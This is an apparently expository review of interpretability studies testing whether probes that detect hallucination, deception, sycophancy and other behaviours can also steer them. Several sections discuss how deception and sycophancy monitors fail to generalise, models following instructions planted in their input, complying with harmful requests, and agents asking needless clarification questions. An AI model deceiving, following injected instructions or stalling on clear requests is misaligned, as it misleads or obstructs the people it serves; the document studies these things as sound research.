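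Galeone and colleagues tried using this cosine to test whether a detector will steer and concluded that it doesn't work. The cosine of 1 for format came from using the same vector twice. With a separately built detector, the value was near chance for format as well. The two hallucination detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detecting direction to compare. Models with similar cosines also behaved very differently, from making up most answers to refusing every time.

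They suggest checking whether the direction that steers also detects. The format direction detects almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This check requires an experiment on the model's behavior, and no angle can replace it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a further reason for caution. Interventions on one refusal direction changed how strongly activations pointed along another at right angles to it, so a cosine of zero doesn't make two directions independent. (A probe's direction can also differ from a steering direction for purely statistical reasons, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains.)

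### Turning the direction by 15 degrees

Galeone and colleagues next tried a compromise between the two directions:

new direction = cos θ · (detecting direction) + sin θ · (part of the refusal direction at right angles to it)

At θ = 15°, the result still has a cosine of about 0.97 with the detecting direction, but its cosine with the refusal direction rises from 0.12 to about 0.37. They tested it on new questions, including some with subtle fakes, such as who signed the nonexistent Treaty of Valmora.

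| Questions | Without steering | With the 15° direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fakes (30) | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Subtle fakes (30) | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Well-known facts (25) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure facts (20) | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real but odd-sounding names (10) | 60% correct | 60% correct |

With steering, refusals on the subtle fakes rose from 4 to 18 out of 30 questions. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval for the steered rate of 60 percent runs from about 42 to 75 percent. That is still clearly above the unsteered rate of 13 percent, so the steering works.

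These tests don't show whether the rotation helped. The test on new questions didn't include the unrotated direction, the pure refusal component or a random direction. An earlier test on 20 easier fakes did compare angles. The model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction, 18 at 15 degrees and 16 at 90 degrees. A difference of one or two questions is well within chance, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge. The unrotated direction may have worked because it makes words like "Unfortunately" more likely, and an answer that opens that way tends to continue as a refusal.

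### Pushing wrong answers toward the truth

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, ran a broader test on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict wrong answers from activations just before the first answer token and at the next four positions. They then took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it just before the first token, at the probe's best layer. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

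Roy and colleagues conclude that probes identify correlates of the process by which a model commits to an answer, not the mechanism that drives it. Their experiments can't distinguish this from a second explanation they allow for, that the direction matters but a push at one position and one layer was the wrong way to use it.

The weakness of the probes is a reason to lean toward the second reading, or at least to treat the zero with caution. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, and a direction from a weak probe may be a poor estimate of whatever the model represents. In five of the seven models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector. For Qwen2.5-7B, this probability scored 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the probe. The probe's advantage is that it can raise an alarm before the model has written anything.

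The correction rate stayed at zero even when Roy and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely token. This is surprising because resampling several hundred wrong answers should correct a few by luck. Something in the procedure may have prevented success regardless of the direction used. Trying a push already known to change answers would have shown whether the test could detect a success.

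The most basic problem is that Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes, and even a perfect signal that an answer is wrong doesn't contain the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tried to correct wrong answers in cases where the first token of the right answer was detectable in the model's middle layers. They strengthened the final activation along the right answer's own matrix row, up to the level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, this made the right first token the top prediction in the majority of failures, though most of the full answers were still wrong. The change needed is different for every question, and the experimenter has to know the answer in advance. A single hallucination direction is the same for every question, so it can't supply a missing name. It could make a model hedge or refuse, but those responses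 didn't count as successes.

Medical triage is a fairer test because the model only needs to recognize an emergency. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard, in *Interpretability without actionability*. The model flagged 65 of the hazards, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

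Basu and colleagues then steered along the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards. At high strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses, while a random direction corrected 7. Strengthening 20 sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards changed no outcomes, and neither did strengthening random features, so this test gives little evidence about what any of these features do.

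### The information may take another route

If pushing an activation along one direction doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still be using the information. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, both 1 for an invented entity and both 0 for a real one. A probe that reads only the first number has an AUROC of 1.000. The table shows how intervening on that number would affect refusals under three possible rules.

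| The model refuses if | Raise the first number for a real entity | Set the first number to 0 for an invented entity |
|---|---|---|
| The second number is high | Still answers | Still refuses |
| Both numbers are high | Still answers | Stops refusing |
| Either number is high | Starts refusing | Still refuses |

Under all three rules, the model refuses because the entity is invented. Under the first rule, both interventions fail because the model uses a different direction from the probe's. The second and third rules are nonlinear, and each makes one of the two interventions fail. To show that a model doesn't use the information, an experimenter would have to remove every direction that carries it, then train a new probe to check that nothing is left.

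Research on individual neurons suggests that this kind of redundancy is common. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that fewer than 0.1 percent of neurons were enough to predict hallucinations, and proposed that these neurons drive a tendency to satisfy the user even at the expense of truth. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) set such neurons to zero in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no change. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), however, found that the neurons it selected affected accuracy more than random neurons did. It also found that they were representatives of larger groups that vary together, so the rest of a group may continue to function when a few of its neurons are set to zero.

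Llama-3.2-1B is another example. It refused to answer about any of the invented entities that Galeone and colleagues tested and still answered questions about real ones, although its detecting and refusing directions had a cosine of only 0.20. They interpret this as evidence that detecting and acting are separate faculties, but accept that a model that refuses only invented entities must be using some information about which ones are invented. They suggest that this information travels along another detecting direction or a nonlinear path. Llama also responded to the 15-degree direction. When they pushed backwards along it, the model made up answers about 12 of 15 invented entities and still answered 15 questions about real ones correctly.

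The best evidence that Gemma also uses the information comes from earlier work on the same 2B chat model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for sparse-autoencoder features that fire on names the model doesn't recognize, whether of athletes, films, songs or cities. The best ones were in the middle layers. Strengthening the top feature for unknown names, at the end of the name and the tokens that close the question, made the model refuse almost every time, even when the question was about a famous basketball player. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself, which is very large, so the researchers compared it with ten random features at the same strength. When they instead edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were smaller in two larger models.

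Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Later layers contain components that attend to the name and retrieve facts about it, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces that attention. Two important components are in layers 18 and 20. This may explain why amplifying a similar feature at layer 22 had no effect in the experiments by Galeone and colleagues, since the model had already tried to retrieve the facts by then. A heat map from either feature would highlight the name Norlandia, but only the earlier feature fires in time to affect retrieval.

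## Deception, sycophancy and value probes: why detecting and steering directions differ

An accurate hallucination probe may fail to steer because the model uses the same information in another form. Any kind of probe may also fail for a statistical reason: the weights that detect a property most accurately often include large ones on something unrelated to it.

### Half the weight on something irrelevant

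Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first, x₁, rises when a reply is deceptive, but it also rises when the reply has a dramatic style. The second, x₂, depends only on style:

x₁ = s + n + e

x₂ = n

The signal s is 1 for deceptive replies and 0 for honest ones. The style n has a variance of 1, and e is other noise with a variance of 0.1. A detector that reads only x₂ does no better than guessing.

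If the noise is normally distributed and the same for both kinds of reply, the most accurate linear detector has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹ · δ

Here δ is the difference between the two class averages, (1, 0). Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the two numbers vary together. Its rows are (1.1, 1) and (1, 1), and the rows of its inverse are (10, −10) and (−10, 11), so w = (10, −10). Only the ratio matters. The detector computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s + e, and the style has disappeared. The difference of means is δ itself, which reads x₁ alone. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

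AUROC = Φ(gap between averages / √(2 · noise variance))

| Detector | Weights | Noise variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | (1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1.1 | 0.75 |

Half of the better detector's weight is on style, and that half only cancels noise. The example is extreme because x₂ measures style perfectly. If x₂ had its own noise with variance 9, the weights would be in the ratio 10 to −1.

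Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made this argument about linear decoders of brain activity in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A decoder can put a large weight on a sensor that records only noise, which is fine for recognizing a mental state but a serious problem for a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue. The usual remedy, which *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies to brain recordings, is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix Σ. In the example, Σ · (1, −1) = (0.1, 0), which points along x₁ only. For the ideal detector, this always gives the difference of means δ, since Σ · Σ⁻¹ · δ = δ.

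A correct alarm can therefore mark a token where the model has little reason to act. Suppose that later layers use only x₁:

| Reply | x₁ | x₂ | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, plain style | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Honest, dramatic style | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The detector is right both times, but the later layers receive a stronger signal from the honest reply. A push along (1, −1) would also change the style, which would take up half of its squared length. If the later layers instead compute x₁ − x₂, a push along the detector's direction works better than an equally long push along the difference of means. The argument explains why the two directions differ, but which one steers better depends on what the later layers compute.

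It also gives a reason to expect the detector to do worse on new data. If x₁ varies for a reason that doesn't affect x₂, subtracting x₂ adds noise. Replacing the shared style with equal but independent noise lowers the detector's AUROC to 0.69, below the 0.75 of the difference of means.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio compared detecting and steering directions on three behaviors. For deception, they used the transcripts about Pluto. For high stakes, they contrasted low-stakes messages, such as a request for help designing a park, with high-stakes ones, such as a message about a dam that might fail. In one sycophancy example, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or says it is in Kyrgyzstan. Some candid replies agree with a professor who is right, so a probe that detects only agreement would misclassify them as sycophantic.

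They trained five probes for each behavior, using the last token, the average over tokens or, for logistic regression only, learned token weights. The AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 1.000 on new examples similar to the training data, but most were much lower on different kinds of data.

To measure steering, Bajwa and Poesio pushed the model's activations on a transcript without the behavior and asked the model, yes or no, whether the behavior was present. An effect of 1 means the answer moved by the full gap between transcripts with and without the behavior. Each table cell lists results on the different data for the three directions they steered with, in this order: difference of means, logistic regression on averaged tokens, and logistic regression with learned token weights. The steering effects are for pushes of strength 2.

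| Test data | Detection (AUROC) | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, same answer under two instructions | 0.992 / 0.974 / 0.989 | 0.05 / −0.09 / 0.01 |
| Deception, role-play with different answers | 0.654 / 0.706 / 0.657 | 0.35 / 0.04 / 0.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.737 / 0.774 / 0.755 | 1.34 / 0.32 / 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.802 / 0.825 / 0.861 | 0.40 / about 0 / 0.77 |

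For role-play and high stakes, logistic regression detects best and the difference of means steers best, as earlier work found for truthfulness. The deception probes did well when the instructions alone made an answer deceptive, as in their training data, but poorly when a character told an ordinary lie, such as a student inventing a family emergency. High-stakes detection also weakened on real conversations, by more than the AUROCs indicate. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of low-stakes examples, logistic regression on averaged tokens caught 86 percent of high-stakes messages like those in training but only 5 percent of those in real conversations.

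Sycophancy doesn't fit the pattern, probably because the replies share a template and differ mainly in the final answer. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes this difference. The version with learned weights can concentrate on the answer, and it steered best. The best sycophancy detector was the difference of means at the last token (0.879), but Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with it.

The scaling of the pushes may also have favored the difference of means. A strength of 1 is supposed to carry one class average onto the other. A push along any other direction can't do that exactly, so it presumably closes the gap only in that detector's own score. Its length is then

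length of push = ‖δ‖ · cos(angle between w and δ)

which is always shorter than the push along δ. In the two-number example, the pushes would be (0.5, −0.5) and (1, 0), so the detector's push would change x₁ half as much.

The difference of means is also not reliably safe to steer with. When Galeone and colleagues steered a model along it to make the model notice invented entities, the model made up more answers. In the sycophancy experiment, steering at strength 1 raised a second model's rating of how sycophantic the replies were from 1.0 to 9.4 out of 10, but moved the yes-or-no measure the wrong way, to −0.92. At strength 2, the replies were incoherent. On the two unfamiliar deception sets, steering along any of the directions hardly changed the ratings of written replies.

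### What the sycophancy display shows

In one exchange scored with Bajwa and Poesio's interface, a user who doesn't care about money asks about quitting a job, and the reply is enthusiastic. The high scores, shown in red, are concentrated on "Yes, of course".

That may not be an explanation, because the same words might turn red if the user had a sensible plan. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the probes separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. An easy check would be to keep the reply and change the user's plan to one that deserves it. The interface also centers the colors on the reply's average score, so even a candid reply will have some tokens on the red side.

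The steering results provide little evidence about this display. The sycophancy score comes from layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, using new directions the researchers fitted there. The gap was similar for high stakes, with detection at layer 20 and steering at layers 6 to 10.

### Values in a question and values in an answer

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, report a much larger gap between detecting and steering. They wanted a model to emphasize one of four values in answers about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. Logistic-regression probes detected which values a question involved, with a mean F1 of 0.78. They steered with the average change in activations when the model answered in the role of someone who holds the value.

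In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between matching directions were 0.01 to 0.09. Two random directions with the same number of dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.012. The cosine for accuracy, 0.09, is clearly above the random range, but the two directions are still about 85 degrees apart.

The probe's average F1 of 0.78 is less impressive given that always answering yes for all four values would average about 0.65. About 91 percent of the questions involve accuracy, so always answering yes for that value would give an F1 of about 0.96, higher than the probe's 0.93.

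The near-zero cosines are also less surprising than they look, because the probes learned what a question is about, while the steering directions capture how an answer changes when the model adopts a role. A question about flood defenses can involve social justice even if the answer never mentions it. To show that detecting and steering the *same* property require different directions, the researchers would have needed to train probes on the answers.

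Pan and colleagues' own results on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B contradict their claim that the probe directions are "causally inert". A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers to the same question and chose the one that emphasized a given value more. If steering had no effect, the steered answer would win 50 percent of the time.

| Direction | Wins on the intended value | Wins on the other values | Difference in points |
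|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 |
| Role-based | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Role-based, corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |

The probe directions steered as well as the uncorrected role-based ones. The correction helps because the role-based directions overlap heavily, apparently sharing a general tendency to be opinionated. Suppose two of them have a cosine of 0.8. To move an activation by 1 along the first without moving it along the second, the system has to add 2.8 times the first and subtract 2.2 times the second. This subtraction is the steering counterpart of canceling noise. A large negative coefficient on social justice may only serve to remove what that direction shares with the intended one.

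### Confining a probe to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tried to build probes that both detect and steer. They define the expression of a concept as the total probability of words associated with it. For a small push, the change in this probability is approximately a product of three factors:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

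Capacity is how strongly the push affects the model's next-word scores. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is their total probability, so it is 0.3 for q = 0.1 and 0.01 for q = 0.0001. The same push has about one-thirtieth of the effect in the second case. Alignment is the correlation between the words the push makes more likely and the words that express the concept.

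They tested this with difference-of-means directions for 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering toward a concept suppressed it. Alignment also varied with the context. For most of the models, the most effective directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A fixed direction can therefore steer well on average but have the opposite effect on the text that triggered an alarm.

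To improve the probes, Shafran and Geva first found the directions with high capacity. For each activation h in the training texts, they computed

G = Jᵀ · F · J

J describes how a small change in each number in h changes the next-word scores, and F converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. For a small push v, vᵀGv measures how much the predictions shift. They computed G for the predictions at the same token and the next seven, averaged it over the texts, and kept the 128 directions with the largest effects, out of roughly 3,600 to 4,100. They then trained a linear probe as usual, but after each update they removed the part of its weights outside these directions.

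If later layers ignored x₂ in the two-number example, this procedure would leave only x₁ and reduce the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.75. In the actual experiments, detection worsened much less, with median accuracy falling from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17 percent for Llama, 23 percent for Mistral, 57 percent for Qwen and 118 percent for Gemma. However, the confined probes often only matched the difference of means at steering, so the procedure mostly removed the disadvantage of using a probe.

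A score from such a probe is more likely to explain the model's behavior than an ordinary probe's score, because the probe reads only directions that can affect the next few words. But the calculation of G doesn't use the concept, and it averages over many texts, so a high score may still come from a direction that has little effect, or the wrong effect, at the highlighted token.

### Choosing components by their effects

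Researchers can also use interventions to choose where to steer. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) did this for attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. They gave a model a request such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and replaced one head's output with its output when the request asked for verse. They then measured how much more likely the verse answer became relative to the prose one, ranked the heads by this effect, and steered the highest-ranked ones.

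Across three models, three tasks and three ways of steering, the average success rate was 40 percent with heads chosen this way, 34 percent with heads chosen by probe accuracy, and 27 percent with random heads. The new method's heads did better than the probe-chosen heads in 18 of the 27 combinations, equally well in 3 and worse in 6. On the verse task in Qwen, one way of steering succeeded 45 percent of the time with the probe-chosen heads and 20 percent with the new method's.

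These averages come from the same 50 prompts that the researchers used to choose the heads and build the steering vectors. On other data sets, success rates were 10 to 30 percent for reducing sycophancy and 40 to 80 percent for refusal. On the original prompts, sycophancy was so easy to steer that using a random 3 percent of the heads could give a success rate of 100 percent, so successfully steering it through a particular head would be very weak evidence that the head normally controls sycophancy.

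The method also did much better than choosing heads by ablation (switching them off), which averaged 0.26, about the same as chance. The heads that matter most when removed are apparently not the best ones to steer, so ablation and steering can identify different parts of a model as important.

### Did the push move the judgment or the letter?

Steering can succeed for a reason unrelated to the property the direction is named after. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this on questions about whether an action in a given setting is taboo, normal or expected. They built steering directions with the answers labeled A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Steering toward "expected" made C more likely, but it could have favored either the judgment or the letter.

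To find out which, they kept the push fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected", the push should favor A if it acts on the judgment, and still favor C if it acts on the letter. The table shows the average change in preference over all three pairs of answers, in log-probability, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended judgment |
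|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under every new labeling, the effect of the push depended more on the answer's letter than on the judgment that letter stood for. Under two of them, the push moved the model away from the intended judgment. Tests using only the original labels would have made the push look like a large success.

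Gao and colleagues then found the few directions that most affect the choice between letters. The part of the push along these directions made up 15.4 percent of its squared length but produced 96.3 percent of its effect on the letters, while the rest produced 1.0 percent. When they built the steering direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the effect on the letters almost vanished.

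This complicates the fix that Shafran and Geva proposed. A direction can strongly affect the output because it represents a judgment or because it selects an answer token, and sensitivity doesn't distinguish the two. Shafran and Geva avoided this problem in their evaluation by rating freely written text. The yes-or-no test in the safety study is more vulnerable to it, although the researchers pushed only the transcript's tokens, not the position where the model answers. Asking whether the assistant was *honest*, so that "no" indicates deception, would test whether the effect follows the judgment or the answer token.

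The letter effect isn't universal. On another data set of moral judgments, steering followed the intended meaning under all five new labelings, and in some tests it pushed Qwen toward the meaning but the other models toward the letter. Free-form answers can also disagree with multiple-choice ones. A published refusal direction strongly pushed Llama 2 toward the refusing option in a multiple-choice test but didn't increase refusals in written answers, while a sycophancy direction did the reverse.

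### When steering supports an explanation

It is easy to credit the value study's steering results to the wrong score, because its role-based directions are almost at right angles to the probes. Successful steering with those directions is almost no evidence about why a probe fired. The Assistant Axis provides better evidence because the system scores and caps the same direction, and researchers judged the written answers.

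Even steering along the detector's own direction usually tests only whether that direction can *induce* the behavior. Bajwa and Poesio steered examples that didn't already show the behavior, and negative steering on these had no consistent effect. Explaining a detector's alarm requires testing whether steering can suppress the behavior in examples where the model is already being deceptive or sycophantic. Bajwa and Poesio list suppression as future work and note that its results may not mirror those for induction.

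## Scores read before the model acts: committed answers and agent errors

A score can explain why a model was about to misbehave only if it relates to what the model does next. A probe that marks "Yes, of course" as sycophantic is scoring words the model has already written. With reasoning models and agents, researchers can take the score while the model is still working toward its answer or action.

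### Detecting a behavior and predicting it

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, measured how likely a behavior was at each point in a model's reasoning. They cut a response after every sentence, had the model finish it at least ten times from each cut, and counted how often the behavior appeared. In one example, a model complied with a harmful request 70 percent of the time when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to" and 40 percent of the time when it began with "Alright, so I need to". Repeated attempts at the same prompt led to different outcomes for 23 to 88 percent of prompts, depending on the model and behavior. For those prompts, a probe at the start of the response can at best estimate the probability of the behavior, because the outcome is not yet fixed.

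They trained a linear probe to predict this probability from the activation at the end of each sentence. On new prompts, it correctly identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91 percent of the time. They trained a second probe of the same design only on final answers, which is how researchers usually build detectors and steering directions. It did about as well as the first on final answers but much worse on the reasoning, especially early on.

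Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behavior differently. A simpler explanation may be that the probe's scores all run too high on reasoning text. Both measures in the study depend on the scores' actual values, so such a probe would do badly even if it ranked the sentences correctly. Reporting AUROC, which depends only on ranking, would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a developer can't take a threshold from finished answers and apply it to reasoning.

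The system steers with the predictive probe by having the model write ten candidates for each next sentence and keeping the one with the highest or lowest score. One test used Reddit posts in which most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B sided with the poster 69.7 percent of the time without steering, 13.8 percent when steered one way and 93.9 percent when steered the other. However, 8 and 15 percent of the steered answers had no usable verdict. Some effects were much smaller. Steering reduced the rate at which Qwen3-14B followed instructions planted in its input from 79.3 to 72.7 percent.

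Ordinary steering along a difference-of-means direction was about as strong on the DeepSeek model but made the text less fluent in 9 of 12 settings, compared with 1 of 12 for sentence selection. On gpt-oss-20b, it was stronger for three behaviors and ruined almost all the outputs for the other three.

Sentence selection works whenever the score predicts the outcome, and it never changes an activation. A classifier that read only the text would therefore steer just as well if it predicted just as well. Kortukov and colleagues compared their probe with random guessing and with always predicting the average, but not with a text-only classifier. The activation steering in their comparison used a direction from final answers, so they also didn't test whether steering along the predictive direction changes behavior.

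### Answers that come before the reasoning

The strongest positive case comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso's *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026). They gave five Gemma and Qwen models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". A difference-of-means probe at the final colon predicted the model's eventual answer before the model had written anything.

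They also tested how much the answer depended on the written reasoning by replacing it with an ellipsis or with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by ellipsis | Answers changed by false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behavior | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
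| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the models had nearly always settled on an answer before reasoning, but contrary reasoning could still change it. Predicting the answer before the reasoning worked least well on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

Cox and colleagues then added multiples of the probe's direction to every token the model generated. This often flipped the answer, and for every model and task it did so more often than adding a random direction of equal length at right angles to the probe's. As the multiples grew, the random direction's flip rate generally leveled off near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Only flips beyond the random direction's rate count as evidence for the probe's direction. The gap between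 the two rates was widest in the larger models, where random directions flipped fewer answers.

Even so, the experiment doesn't quite test the score. The probe reads the activation at the colon, but the push begins at the next token, so the activation that produced the score never changes. A direct test would replace that activation with the colon's activation from a question with the opposite answer. The push also continues while the model writes its answer, so it may partly affect the choice of words there. Shuffling which letter meant "yes" rules out a simple preference for one letter, the problem that Gao and colleagues found, but not a preference for the option that contains the word "Yes". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ending the push before the final answer.

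They argue that the push did more than damage the model, because it often produced coherent reasoning for the wrong answer. One steered model generated the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, followed by a conclusion consistent with it. Other models generated correct reasoning and then an answer that contradicted it, such as identifying limes as the cheapest fruit and then rejecting the statement that limes are the cheapest. But in a sample of 200 flipped answers, a judge model classified only 47 as coherent reasoning from false premises. In 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either, which looks more like general damage.

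The result also didn't carry over to gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model tested. The probe still predicted its answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly any more of them than steering in a random direction did.

Results are similar for decisions to use a tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that models' decisions to call a tool could be read before any reasoning and that steering could change them. Steering with a true-or-false direction of similar norm from an unrelated task changed none of the decisions. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering switched the model to a different named tool in 56 to 78 percent of new pairs. At the last layer, raising the output score of the tool's name worked at least as well, so steering there may only make the name more likely.

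### Correctness read early, with no way to improve it

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be right and then to make it right. The looped model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Using the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion in those 48 tokens.

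A probe could achieve this by recognizing hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, those token probabilities and a few facts about each question, such as its length and number of proof steps, reached 0.681, and the activations reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the gain was too uncertain to show that the activations added anything.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting something about the particular attempt. But a classifier based on words and letter sequences in the same 48 tokens managed 75 percent, so much of that information was also visible in the text. In a larger set of pairs, the probe did well mainly when the model went on to state the wrong answer sooner than the right one (76 percent, against 52 percent for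 other pairs), so it may have been detecting that the model was about to answer early.

Probes that forecast agent failure may also be detecting task difficulty. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes predicted after one round whether an agent would fail, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two models on the TextCraft benchmark. On the WebShop benchmark, one model's AUROC rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps each task entirely in the training or the test data and compares its probes with a baseline that uses only length and number of turns. This split stops a probe from scoring well by memorizing tasks, but the probe can still learn to recognize hard ones. To rule that out, researchers have to compare runs of the same task, as Kirin did.

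Kirin next tried to raise the success rate by steering, choosing the direction in seven ways. These included the probe's weights, the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers, the gradient of a probe's score, and small networks trained to produce a useful direction. None consistently changed the success rate. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, because changing the reading doesn't change what it measures.

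These tests were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and some used only six tasks. In the clearest test of a trained network, the network made four attempts at each of 12 new tasks. It got 23 of the 48 attempts right (47.9 percent) when steered along a probe's direction, 22 (45.8 percent) when steered along a random direction, and 21 (43.8 percent) without steering. The steering was also very weak, and the directions came from older probes, not from the one that read the first 48 tokens.

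This result doesn't contradict Cox and colleagues' result, because they steered the model much more strongly and at every generated token. Their direction also specifies an answer, yes or no. Like the hallucination directions described earlier, a direction for "this will be correct" is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answer to a particular question.

### Agents that ask needless questions

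In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied agents that ask for clarification they don't need. For example, a user asks an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though the workspace contains only one such draft. Four of the five models did this on 84 to 90 percent of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did it on 36 percent. To control for wording, the researchers paired every clear request with an ambiguous one that used the same words but had different items in the workspace.

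Linear probes at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the agent would ask or act, with an AUROC of 0.997 to 1.000. Zavattari and colleagues required probes trained on shuffled labels to fall to chance. Passing this check doesn't show that a probe reads a decision, because the models always chose their most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined what they did. On Qwen2.5-3B, a baseline that used only the words and layout of the workspace reached 0.93 to 0.99. This is a more serious challenge than the word-count baselines for compliance probes, because here the target is the model's own behavior. Zavattari and colleagues therefore based their claims on interventions.

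With d for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they changed the activation at that one token to

new h = h + (c − h · d) · d

which sets the score to c and leaves everything at right angles to d alone. They tried two values of c. One was the average score in episodes where the model acted. The other went past that average by the full gap between the two groups. If needless questions averaged 5 and direct actions averaged 1 (invented figures), the two settings would be 1 and −3. The table shows how many needless questions each change turned into actions.

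| Model | Score set to the average for acting | Score set beyond it | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 12% | 83% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% | 0 of 24 |

The larger change clearly gives control over the decision. On Qwen, 95 percent of the edited episodes ended with the agent acting on the correct item. But the first column is more relevant to explaining an alarm, because it shows what would have happened if the score had been at an ordinary level for acting. In four of the five models, the agent would usually have asked anyway.

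The random-direction control is weak because this kind of edit barely moves the activation along a random direction. Zavattari and colleagues say the control tests only the editing machinery, and they didn't run it at the larger setting.

They also tried a "style" direction, the difference between activations when the instructions said always to ask and when they said never to ask. On Qwen it turned 5 of 74 questions into actions, compared with 15 for the probe's direction at its ordinary setting. On Gemma it turned all 76, compared with 9. A display that reported Gemma's probe score would name a quantity that predicts the question almost perfectly and yet gives less control over it than another direction does. (The size of the pushes may also have differed.)

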